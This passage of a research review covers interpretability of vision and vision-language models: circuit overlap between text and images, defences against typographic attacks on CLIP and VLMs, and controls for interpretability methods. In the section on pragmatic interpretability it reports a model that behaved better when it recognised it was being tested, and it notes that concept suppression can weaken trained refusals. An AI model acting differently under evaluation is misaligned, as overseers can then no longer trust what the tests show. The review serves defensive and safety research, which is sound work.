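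The corrected overlap averaged 18%. It was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the answer position. If the circuits were the same size, 12% would mean they shared roughly a quarter of their components, and 38% would mean they shared a little over half.

These figures probably understate how much the circuits have in common. Qwen2's circuit for colour order contains 2% of all components for text and 8% for images. If the sizes differed by the same ratio at the query positions, $J$ could be at most 0.25 there, even if the image circuit contained the whole text circuit. The search is also noisy, and Méloux and colleagues' circuits for text tasks changed considerably when they resampled the prompts. Comparing text circuits found from two separate halves of the prompts would show how much of the difference between text and image circuits is due to noise.

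The amount of overlap also depends on what the components do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, looked for heads that attend from a question to the relevant evidence in a long document. In six vision-language models, the top 5% of heads for finding text and the top 5% for finding images shared 51% of their members on average. When the researchers showed the text evidence as an image of the same words, the overlap with the text heads was 79%. For these heads, the content of the evidence seems to matter more than its format.

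Switching off the heads identified in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its score on questions about slides from 71.2% to 8.9%, while switching off random heads lowered it to 52.6%. However, the list of heads depends on the scoring method. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) compares two ways of scoring text and image heads. As the lists got longer, the overlap between text and image heads rose from 0.14 to 0.38 with one method and fell from 0.33 to 0.21 with the other.

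### Swapping parts between circuits

Two circuits can do the same job with different components, so Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the sub-circuits were interchangeable. For example, they replaced the query components in the text circuit for counting with those from the image circuit, and ran the model on text prompts with only this mixed circuit intact. They did the same in the other direction and averaged the results.

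The scores are scaled so that the original circuit's faithfulness counts as 1 and that of a circuit with random replacement components counts as 0. If the original had a faithfulness of 85%, the random version 25% and the mixed version 79%, the swap would score (79 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 0.9.

Swapping the query or answer sub-circuits had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data sub-circuits lowered it to the level of random components. The language model therefore seems to handle the question and produce the answer in much the same way for both formats, but to process images and text differently.

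Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components at the query positions do similar jobs, which would be a form of redundancy. But the few components that the two sub-circuits share may account for most of the performance. Swapping would then succeed even if the remaining components were useless or did different things. The random control can't rule this out, because it replaces the shared components too. Makou and colleagues found a shared core of this kind in text circuits. Running the shared components alone, or swapping only the others, would show which explanation is right.

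In either case, low overlap did not mean different functions. High overlap wouldn't guarantee the same function either, because a head can attend to different things in two tasks and copy different information. Even within one task, different tests can pick out different heads. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave VLMs several pictures and a question about one of them. They ranked heads by how reliably each head attended to the right picture, and again by how well a small trained network could identify that picture from the head's output. The two rankings shared only 35 to 47 of their top 100 heads. Researchers therefore need to test separately which components a model uses and what those components do.

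### Moving late image vectors to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of the accuracy gap at the data positions, since the circuits differed most there. For each visual token, they found the most similar token in the matching text prompt at the same layer. Similarity rose with depth, but mostly after the necessary image information had already moved to later positions. They suspected that visual tokens become similar to text too late to be fully useful.

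Back-patching tests this by running the model on a picture, saving the visual tokens' vectors from a late layer, and running the model again with those vectors inserted at an earlier layer. For Gemma's counting task, the best result came from moving vectors from around layer 36 to around layer 5. The question's tokens could then attend to the more text-like vectors from an early layer onward.

Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Pixtral's accuracy rose by 17.8 points on sentiment, where the gap was 28.6 points, but by only 2.4 on facts, where the gap was 38.4. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. Nikankin and colleagues chose the best pair of layers for each model and task, which will have inflated the gains somewhat.

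Back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra processing, which might help for reasons unrelated to text. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts, and in roughly 79% of cases the gain was smaller than for images. But several text tasks had little room for improvement. Qwen2 already answered 99.2% of the written arithmetic questions correctly, so back-patching could have added at most 0.8 points. A fairer control would use only text tasks with more room to improve, such as counting, where Pixtral scored 49.3%.

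Visual tokens may also resemble text earlier than this explanation assumes. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with word vectors from several layers of the language model, using about three million captions. Visual tokens in the early layers were most similar to word vectors from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. Nikankin and colleagues compared tokens only within the same layer, so they would have missed this match. By Krojer and colleagues' measure, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens on average across 15 VLMs, compared with 24% with the logit lens.

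If visual tokens start out resembling partly processed text, the early layers may be unsuited to them. Back-patching would then help both by making the visual tokens more like text and by giving them more processing before the question's tokens attend to them. The accuracy gains show that the timing of image processing matters, but they don't establish why.

### Labelling image patches with text features

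*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that many visual features are hard to put into words. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by reusing features that already have labels. Their method, VISTA, keeps the image encoder and the language model fixed and trains only the adapter between them. Normally, an adapter learns to make the language model produce the right caption or answer. VISTA adds a second term to the loss:

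$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \big\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e_l) - e_l\big\|_2^2$$

Here $e_l$ is a visual token's vector at layer $l$, $\mathrm{SAE}_l(e_l)$ is its reconstruction by an SAE trained on text, and $M$ is the first five layers. The SAE accurately reconstructs only vectors similar to the text vectors it was trained on, so the extra term pushes visual tokens towards combinations of text features.

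A second model checked the labels by comparing the picture with the descriptions of the three most active features in each layer. A layer counted as a match if at least one description fitted something in the picture. With DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma 2 2B as the language model, VISTA roughly tripled the match rate.

Kravets and colleagues then edited the visual tokens. To replace a cat with a dog, they added the "dog" direction to the patches that showed the cat, and to remove the cat they subtracted the "cat" direction. A judge model scored the new description 2 if the edit worked and nothing else was wrong, 1 if it worked but the description contained invented details, and 0 if it failed. The table shows mean scores over 100 photographs:

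| Method | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| The same without the SAE term | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Best earlier method, using CLIP | 1.06 | 0.99 |

The second row shows that the SAE term is essential, because the editing procedure was otherwise the same. The comparison with earlier methods is less clear, because VISTA did worse than those methods when it also used CLIP. Its advantage depends on DINOv2, which keeps information about an object in the patches that show it. With Gemma 2 2B, the patch that most activated an object's feature was inside the object's bounding box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20.1% for CLIP.

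Subtracting an object's direction removes the object without specifying what should replace it, and this often had side effects. Removal worked in 96 of the 100 photographs, but in 49 of those the model described things that weren't there. After the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting there.

Kravets and colleagues take the edits as causal evidence that visual tokens share a space with text. The tokens do share one after VISTA's training, but the training was designed to produce that result. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that, without such training, visual tokens matched text features only in the middle to late layers of Gemma 2 2B. Kravets and colleagues found the same delay in two Gemma models, but in Llama 3.1 8B the match never appeared without the SAE term.

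VISTA therefore shows that a simple adapter can translate patch vectors into labelled text features, but not that the encoder itself uses those features. If the SAE has no feature for something in an image, such as a rare object, the label will probably be a broader concept that has one.

### Tracing a picture through the language model

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied how features in one layer activate features in the next. They replaced each MLP in Gemma-3-4B's language model with a transcoder and traced which features contributed to the next word on a given prompt. They then grouped similar features by hand to get a readable circuit. The tracing holds attention patterns fixed, so it can show what information reached a token but not why a head attended where it did.

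In one experiment, researchers gave the model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. They suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and turned on those found with a picture of Earth. The output and the features in later layers then changed to concepts related to Earth, so the visual features affected the answer.

In another case, the model answered "5" for a picture of a six-fingered hand. The researchers found visual features for a hand that led directly to features for the number five, but none for six. The model rated "6" no more likely than unrelated digits such as 1 or 7. The researchers suspect that the encoder didn't represent the extra finger strongly enough, though it's also possible that the language model ignored it. Training a classifier to tell five fingers from six using the visual tokens would help separate these explanations. If the classifier failed,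 the encoder would be the more likely cause.

Features that combined an object's appearance with its meaning emerged only from about layer 20 of 34. In earlier layers, most features responded either to images or to text, which fits the lack of overlap between the data sub-circuits. But this depth may be specific to Gemma. *Through the LENS* (2026) divides activations into small clusters and counts those that mix image and text tokens. In the VLM LLaVA, the number of mixed clusters rose from 0 at layer 8 to 472 at layer 29. In another model, it fell from 464 at layer 9 to 128 at layer 27.

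Yang and colleagues' results are best read as case studies. They come from one model, with its MLPs replaced by transcoders, and the researchers judged the effects of their interventions by inspection. Computing feature activations for a single graph took about 20 hours on one high-end GPU, so it is hard to test whether the same circuit appears across many images.

### What this leaves open about image classifiers

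These circuits and heads, and the heads that *Head Pursuit* reversed, are all in the language model. Many of them probably existed before the model processed any images. Of the 58 top heads for finding text in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also among the top heads in the text-only model it came from. Park and colleagues found that VLMs with different image encoders but the same kind of language model shared 80 to 86 of their top 100 heads for attending to the right picture. When a VLM uses the same heads for text and images, it may be reusing heads that it learned from text, which a classifier trained only on images doesn't have.

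The swap test worked at the query and answer positions, but an image classifier doesn't process a question or generate words. Its task is closest to the processing of the picture, where swapping failed. That failure doesn't show that image classifiers and language models use different mechanisms, because the two data sub-circuits have different work to do. The encoder has already done much of the recognition before the visual tokens reach the language model, whereas the language model has to process written words from the beginning.

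The encoder is the part of a VLM that most resembles an image classifier, and DINOv2 is especially relevant because it learned without captions. Krojer and colleagues trained a small adapter network on captioned pictures and found most of DINOv2's visual tokens interpretable too. So an encoder trained only on images can hold information that an adapter can translate for a language model, but this doesn't explain how the encoder computes that information. Researchers could study this by switching off heads in DINOv2 and using VISTA's labels to see which concepts disappear from which patches. As a control, they could switch off random heads from the same layers.

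## What does this work offer AI safety?

The most thoroughly measured safety use is defending CLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone places text in an image to change the model's answer. For example, CLIP will usually classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if the word "goose" is written on it. An attacker needs only a pen and a sticky note, and many vision-language models can inherit this weakness because they use CLIP as their image encoder.

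### Switching off the heads that read

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where text enters CLIP's representation of an image. At each layer of several OpenCLIP models, they trained two linear classifiers on the CLS token, one to name the object in the image and one to name the word written over the object. Object accuracy rose gradually with depth, while word accuracy stayed low in the early layers and then climbed steeply in the second half of the network, ending above 99%.

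To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head $h$ by how much of its attention went there:

$$T_h = \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention from the CLS token to patch $t$ in picture $x$. A search then switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest score, by zeroing what each head adds to the CLS token and leaving the patches alone. A head stayed off only if this improved accuracy on attacked pictures. The search stopped once accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a full point or ten heads in a row had failed to help. In ViT-B, it removed 8 of the 144 heads.

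As a baseline, they also tried a standard text detector that finds any writing in the picture and blurs it heavily. The table shows accuracy on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with a misleading class name added:

| OpenCLIP model | No defence | Heads switched off | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
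| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off the heads changed accuracy on the ordinary pictures by less than 0.7 points. It also raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on a set of 1,000 photographs with real handwritten notes, so the heads respond to handwriting as well as computer-generated text.

A further experiment gives good evidence that these heads carry the text. Hufe and colleagues found that the attacks worked less often when they forced the selected heads to put more of their attention on the CLS token, and more often when they forced the attention back onto the patches. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attends more to the patches when a picture contains writing. They suggest that it otherwise uses the CLS token as an attention sink, which would be another case of a head using a sink to do nothing.

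The defence removes much of the model's ability to read. ViT-B's accuracy on a test of recognising words in photographs fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend these models only where manipulated text is a bigger risk than missing real text. Diagnosing skin lesions may be one such case. Misleading labels lowered a medical CLIP model's accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads chosen on a different dataset raised it to 81.4%.

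Blurring did better than removing the heads in all five models, with almost no loss on ordinary pictures. It has to run on every image, whereas removing the heads adds no computation once the search for them is done. Most people who just want a more robust classifier should probably still try blurring first. The heads are more useful for explaining the failure, since they show where CLIP moves written words into the vector it uses to classify.

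### Steering the connections that carry text

To turn the circuits that Vi-CD finds for typographic attacks into a defence, Żukowska and colleagues compared each component's output on pictures with and without the added text. The average difference, after rescaling the outputs to the same length, gave a direction $v$ for every patch. During use, they subtracted part of whatever pointed along it:

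$$h' = h - \alpha \, \max\!\left(0, \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\right) v$$

Suppose $v$ is (1, 0) and a component outputs (3, 4). With a steering strength $\alpha$ of 0.5, the output becomes (1.5, 4), and with a strength of 1 it becomes (0, 4). An output of (−1, 4) stays as it is, because it already points away from $v$.

They tested OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 with words that they had already found effective, in three layouts: one large word, many small ones, and a "bezel" of text around the border. The attack succeeds if the model answers with the written word. Each cell gives the result before and after steering:

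| Layout | Attack success | Accuracy, attacked pictures | Accuracy, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small text | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Bezel | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers set the steering strength at the point where attack success had fallen by 90%, so the size of that fall was largely their choice. The effect on accuracy is more informative. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.2 points with steering against large text, 1.4 against small text and 7.2 against bezels. On attacked pictures, steering recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy for large and small text but less than half for bezels, so a model that no longer gives the attack's intended answer may still fail to give the correct one.

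The success rates before steering are suspiciously similar. In a separate test, the attack word "ambulance" fooled the model 40.1% of the time as large text, 62.0% as small text and 71.4% as a bezel. But in the defence experiment, it started at about 41% for both small text and bezels, and other words show the same pattern. Perhaps the researchers tested all three rows on large text and varied only the pictures they used to build the defence. If so, the last row measures how well a defence built from bezels works against large text, and the experiment didn't test any defence against bezels.

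Steering the same number of randomly chosen connections damaged accuracy about as much as steering the circuit's connections, but lowered attack success much less. Steering only connections from outside the circuit sometimes made the attacks more successful. The circuit therefore contains connections that matter for the attack.

Vi-CD's steering also worked when it was restricted to early layers, although Hufe and colleagues found the text in the CLS token only in later layers. Both results can be true if early layers recognise the writing in the patches and later heads copy it to the CLS token. The steering changes the patches as well as the CLS token, so it can remove the text before any head copies it.

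Żukowska and colleagues also tried steering on RoCOCO, a benchmark in which a model must pick the right caption for a photograph. Some wrong captions contain an inserted danger-related word, such as the name of a weapon. The unmodified model ranked these captions too highly for 11.68% of the photographs. Suppressing the circuits for three ImageNet weapon classes in the image encoder lowered that share to between 4.9% and 5.7%, without making the model worse at finding the right caption.

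The random control did much better here. Steering random connections lowered the rate to about 9%, roughly 40% of the improvement from steering the weapon circuits. The weapon circuits still have a clear effect, but it is smaller than the headline figures. The result is also modest for safety, because the failure being tested is choosing a caption that mentions a weapon for a harmless picture, rather than giving someone dangerous help.

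### From CLIP to vision-language models

Dyslexify protects only the CLS token. Many vision-language models take their visual tokens from the patches, which still contain the text after the heads stop writing it to the CLS token. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to these models.

They avoid training a sparse autoencoder by trying many random directions $u$ in each head's output space. For each one, they calculate how the head's output along $u$ at position $i$ would change if the head attended slightly more to patch $j$:

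$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(V_j - F_i)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score before the model converts it to a weight, $A_{ij}$ is the resulting weight, $V_j$ is how far the vector copied from the patch points along $u$, and $F_i$ is the same quantity for the head's whole output. If a patch gets 40% of the attention, $V_j$ is 5 and $F_i$ is 2, the patch scores 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 1.2. A patch scores highly only if the head attends to it and $V_j$ is larger than $F_i$. If patches of text score highly for one of a head's directions, that head is a candidate for removal.

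Liu and colleagues redirect these heads' attention to the CLS token in CLIP, and zero the heads' output at every patch in vision-language models. They report that the first method beats earlier defences on CLIP and that the second substantially improves vision-language models' answers to questions about attacked images. Zeroing the heads' output probably also removes more of the model's ability to read, which is a serious drawback for an assistant that people use to read signs and documents.

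This approach also requires access to the model's weights. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) developed a defence for closed models that changes only the image. They first tested two open vision-language models on 600 questions whose images contained misleading text. The text lowered average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Changing the text's appearance while leaving it readable, for example with a different font or a mild blur, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%.

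Their defence therefore replaces any text in the image that could affect the answer with irrelevant words. It does this twice, using different words, and accepts the new answer only if both edited images lead to it. Otherwise it keeps the original answer, which gives some protection when the question is about the text. Across four models, including the closed GPT-4.1-mini, it corrected 68–75% of the mistakes the attacks had caused and spoiled about 1% or less of the correct answers. It needs several extra model calls per question, but it doesn't require knowing which heads read text.

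### Models that control robots

A model's mistakes about language or images could do more direct harm when the model controls a robot. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In both, a vision-language model processes camera images and a written instruction, then passes the result to a transformer that generates the robot's movements.

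The researchers took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions. They replaced words with synonyms, more general words (such as "fruit" for "apple"), opposite directions, or objects that were not in the scene, or they removed the instruction entirely. They then ran the models on the altered instructions, restored individual layers to their normal values, and measured how far the predicted movements were from the recorded ones.

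Reversing a direction in the instruction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects, mostly in early layers. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T, it mattered about as much as using a synonym. This is worrying because a robot asked for a missing object should presumably stop or ask a question, and these models may instead carry on with whatever task the scene suggests. But the researchers didn't let the models control a robot, so they couldn't see whether this would happen. Both models had also been trained further on these ten tasks, so the objects on the table may have been enough to identify the task. That would make the instruction less important than in an unfamiliar room.

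The study also tested how well gradients estimate the effects of patching. The estimates correlated strongly with the measured effects in GR00T ($r = 0.946$) but barely correlated with them in π0.5 ($r = 0.089$). At several of π0.5's layers, the estimated effect of reversed directions was close to zero, while real patching showed a large one. Anyone who used only gradients to check which layers of π0.5 respond to directions could miss the most important ones.

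### Does vision deserve priority?

The developers of the Prisma toolkit argue that interpretability researchers cannot study only language models, because frontier models are now multimodal. According to one 2024 reply, studying vision is reasonable as a hedge and a sanity check, but not crucial. On this view, the main obstacle is that interpretability has not yet proved very useful for anything, even in language models. If methods did prove useful for text, there would be little reason to expect images to need fundamentally different ones.

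The experiments since then partly support both sides. Edge attribution patching did little better than chance on ViT-B, and two standard measures of SAE quality proved unreliable for vision, so the sanity check was worth doing. But Makou and colleagues found that gradient methods also do badly on some language tasks. So far, work on vision has mostly exposed weaknesses in shared tools. The multimodal argument is a good reason to study how a vision-language model handles text in a photograph, but a weaker reason to study a classifier trained to recognize only ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

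Another argument for studying vision models is that some general insights may be easier to find in them. Image models can do impressive things despite being much smaller than language models. Researchers also have fewer ready-made names for visual concepts, so they may be less tempted to force features into familiar categories. This argument applies best to models that generate or reconstruct images. It applies less well to classifiers, because their classes are a ready-made set of categories and because nobody knows what scores a 1,000-class classifier should give the 999 wrong classes.

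In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in early December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set a higher standard for all such work. The team says it has stopped pursuing the near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and now prefers projects with a "proxy task", a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress towards a specific safety goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

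The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) stressed in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

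The post sets a higher standard for work on toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not generalise. The same reasoning applies to image classifiers, though the post doesn't discuss them. The post also argues that findings about models very different from future systems are mostly useful for testing methods, so comparison with simple baselines is essential. Typographic attacks suit such tests because success is easy to measure. But Hufe and colleagues' own baseline beat their circuit, and Vi-CD's steering has not been compared with blurring.

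One objection to this approach, which the team concedes may be true, is that the most important discoveries often come from research with no particular use in mind. Registers are a modest example from vision. Few people would have studied bright spots in attention maps to improve safety, but studying them helped reveal the link with attention sinks in language models.

### What a classifier can reveal about deception

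An image classifier is a good place to test a method because researchers know what each photograph shows and which word they added to it. They can therefore count the attacks that a defence stops and the correct answers it makes wrong. Nobody has comparable ground truth for Sonnet 4.5. The rise to 8% could mean that the model had been hiding its usual behaviour, or that the direction the researchers subtracted contained something related to misalignment, so that removing it caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts the second explanation but thinks researchers need to check it.

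Failures on classifiers are more informative than successes. If a method can't reliably find the heads that read a large, clearly visible word, researchers should hesitate to trust it to find deception in a much larger model. Success is weaker evidence, partly because a classifier makes the search easier. Each class already has its own row, but researchers have to build a vector for "deception" from examples. That vector may represent only the kind of deception in those examples. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that works on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" but misses strategic deception.

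Classifiers also lack most of what makes deception worrying. A classifier receives one picture and returns one set of scores, so it has no conversation or plan to keep track of. Its training doesn't reward it for working out who is checking its answers. When CLIP labels a cat "goose" because someone wrote that word in the picture, CLIP has made a mistake, and only the person intended to mislead. Finding the heads behind that mistake doesn't show that a language model has goals that heads could represent, or that such goals would be equally concentrated in a few heads.

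Typographic attacks are also fixed in advance, whereas a model that hides its intentions might behave differently under testing. Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to get around their defence, explaining that text attacks offer no gradient for an attacker to follow. An evaluator could still try many words and layouts and report the worst result. Until someone does, we don't know how well the defence works even against a person who adapts to it, let alone against a model that hides its intentions.

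The risk of misuse does carry over to language models, because a method that weakens a concept's components can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

A vision-language model would allow a test closer to deception. Researchers could instruct it to misdescribe a photograph, then check whether they can identify the real object from its activations and which components change the answer. They would still know what was in the photograph and that the description was false. Because the model would be lying on request, the test could help validate a lie detector but would not show whether a model has deceptive goals of its own.

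## What would an interpretability that works in every domain require?

Comparisons between text and images have often differed in more than the type of input. Su and colleagues, for example, used different kinds of concept vector for their language models and their vision transformer, and measured success differently. A fair comparison needs the same definition of a concept in both domains, altered inputs that change only that concept, and tests of what components do as well as where they are. It also needs random controls, a measure of harm to related concepts, and results that repeat across samples and models.

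### Defining the concept and changing it

A shared definition keeps researchers from mistaking a difference between vectors for a difference between models, and it should also cover how the examples are chosen. Su and colleagues found the "tabby cat" heads using photographs that people had labelled, whereas the prompts for "French" were selected using an SAE feature. If that feature also responds to something else, both the vector and the examples will include it. Labelling the examples by hand in both domains would avoid this.

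The altered inputs should differ from the originals only in the concept, or the search will also find components that respond to other changes. When an image model removes a zebra from a photograph, it may leave an unnaturally smooth patch of grass, and a head that detects smooth patches could be mistaken for part of the "zebra" circuit. Researchers could check for this with a sham edit, repainting part of the background while leaving the zebra in place and seeing which components react. Some concepts allow cleaner edits. Changing a car from red to blue leaves its shape and surroundings unchanged, just as replacing "red" with "blue" leaves the rest of a sentence unchanged.

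### Controls with untrained networks

Interpretability methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem is similar to one in neuroscience. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity. A scan involves so many measurements that some will look significant by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests.

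They collect evidence of this for four kinds of method:

- **Attribution:** Maps of the pixels that mattered to a classifier can still look plausible after researchers randomise its weights.
- **Probing:** Small classifiers trained on a network's activations can recover information with surprisingly high accuracy even when the network is random.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** SAEs can find features that look interpretable in untrained transformers.
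- **Causal analysis:** Exhaustive searches of toy models found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. Another language model described a sample of the SAE features, then used the descriptions to predict where each feature was active. In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

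But features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature for the word "cat" is easy to describe, but even an untrained network can have one, because the word is already in the input. An average interpretability score should therefore be paired with a measure of how much each feature generalises. For images, researchers could group similar patches and count how many groups activate each feature.

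Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works with any method. Researchers apply the method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones, and score how well each explanation fits its own network. If $T$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is that of random network $b$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if they all score lower than the trained one.

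One test compared probes on BERT, a language model from Google, with probes on 100 randomised copies of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the word vectors and survived a pass through random layers.

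A test on place names gave a more positive result. The word vectors of a small Pythia model alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Layers with random weights lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so training had added some geographic information.

A word usually reveals more about a topic than a square of pixels does, so a method could look better on text because its input is more informative. Researchers should therefore measure how far each trained network exceeds copies of itself with random weights, then compare those differences.

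More generally, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which experiments the explanation should predict, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation $e$ then has the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(N(q),\, e(q))\big]$$

Here $q$ is an experiment, $N(q)$ is what the network does in it, $e(q)$ is what the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

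A pragmatist might object that an explanation only has to be useful for some task. Méloux and colleagues largely agree, but point out that a meaningless explanation can still score well on a benchmark that has no control. They also exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

However, beating an untrained network shows only that a method detects something the trained network learned, not that the explanation is right. The three "tabby cat" heads would probably beat any three heads in an untrained classifier because training aligns some heads with the class rows. A study also needs to compare them with random heads in the same trained classifier.

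### When do two networks run the same algorithm?

Two networks can have heads at the same depth and still work differently, and Nikankin and colleagues' swap test suggested that different components can do the same job. Causal abstraction defines "same mechanism" in a way that doesn't depend on location or the type of input. Its central idea, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), is that a network and an algorithm should have the same counterfactual behaviour. If changing a step of the algorithm changes its answer, then changing the matching part of the network should change the network's answer in the same way.

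Take the harder task that Lepori and colleagues gave to vision transformers, with two pairs of objects. One algorithm for it has three steps:

1. Let $L$ be "yes" if the left pair matches.
2. Let $R$ be "yes" if the right pair matches.
3. Answer "same" if $L$ and $R$ are equal, and "different" if not.

Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the algorithm answers "different". Changing $R$, which records whether the right pair matches, to "yes" would make the answer "same". To test a network, researchers find the part of its activations that seems to store $R$, replace it with the value from another input whose right pair matches, and check whether the network's answer becomes "same". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

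Because this test doesn't refer to words or pixels, researchers could run it on both a vision transformer given images of the objects and a language model given descriptions of them. If both passed, they would share a mechanism at this level of detail, even if they used different numbers of heads in different layers.

The weak point is how researchers find the part that stores $R$. That part is rarely a single neuron, so they usually learn a map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be as complicated as researchers like, then under fairly mild conditions a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task.

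The main condition is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the exact input. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce activations that lead to it. Because the map does the computation, the test provides no evidence about the network.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the model must work out who receives something. With nonlinear maps, they got 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained language models, which can't do the task. The maps failed on sentences with names they hadn't been trained on, so they had partly memorised the names.

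Linear maps gave more sensible results. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability and was close to perfect only at the end of training. That makes linear maps the natural choice, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that choice. If some concepts in images are regions rather than directions, as Fel and colleagues propose, a linear map could miss a mechanism the two networks share.

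The choice of map can also affect where a variable seems to be. In a three-layer network trained on a version of the two-pair task, linear maps largely failed to recover $L$ and $R$ in the last layer, while nonlinear maps recovered them in every layer.

Causal abstraction is still the best available definition, but researchers comparing text and image models need to choose the kind of map in advance and use it for both. The map should fail on untrained networks and work on words or objects that researchers didn't use to train it. Without these checks, a flexible enough map could make a cat classifier appear to run almost any algorithm.

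### Related concepts and repeated runs

To tell a precise edit from broad damage, each study should report the most similar classes separately from the overall average.

Repeating the search keeps researchers from mistaking an accident of one sample or one training run for a fact about the model. Resampling the examples takes little compute because researchers can reuse the saved activations. Training more models takes more compute, but it is the only way to tell whether a text model and an image model differ more than two models of the same kind do.

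### Does suppression remove the concept?

Showing that some components matter doesn't show that they are the only ones that do. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about one possible solution, introduces this completeness problem with the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. If suppressing some features stops a language model from mentioning the bridge, the model might still have other features for it that nobody has found.

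A small example from Méloux and colleagues shows how the usual faithfulness test can fail to single out one circuit. Two components, A and B, each copy an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off A doesn't change the output, because B still copies $X$. A circuit with only A therefore passes the test, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which to choose, because both have one component.

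Researchers can distinguish these explanations by forcing a component to take a chosen value. If $X$ is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but a circuit that contains only B wrongly predicts 0. Only the full explanation, with both A and B, predicts every result. In a real network, though, nobody has a list of all the backup routes, and some may be active only for certain inputs.

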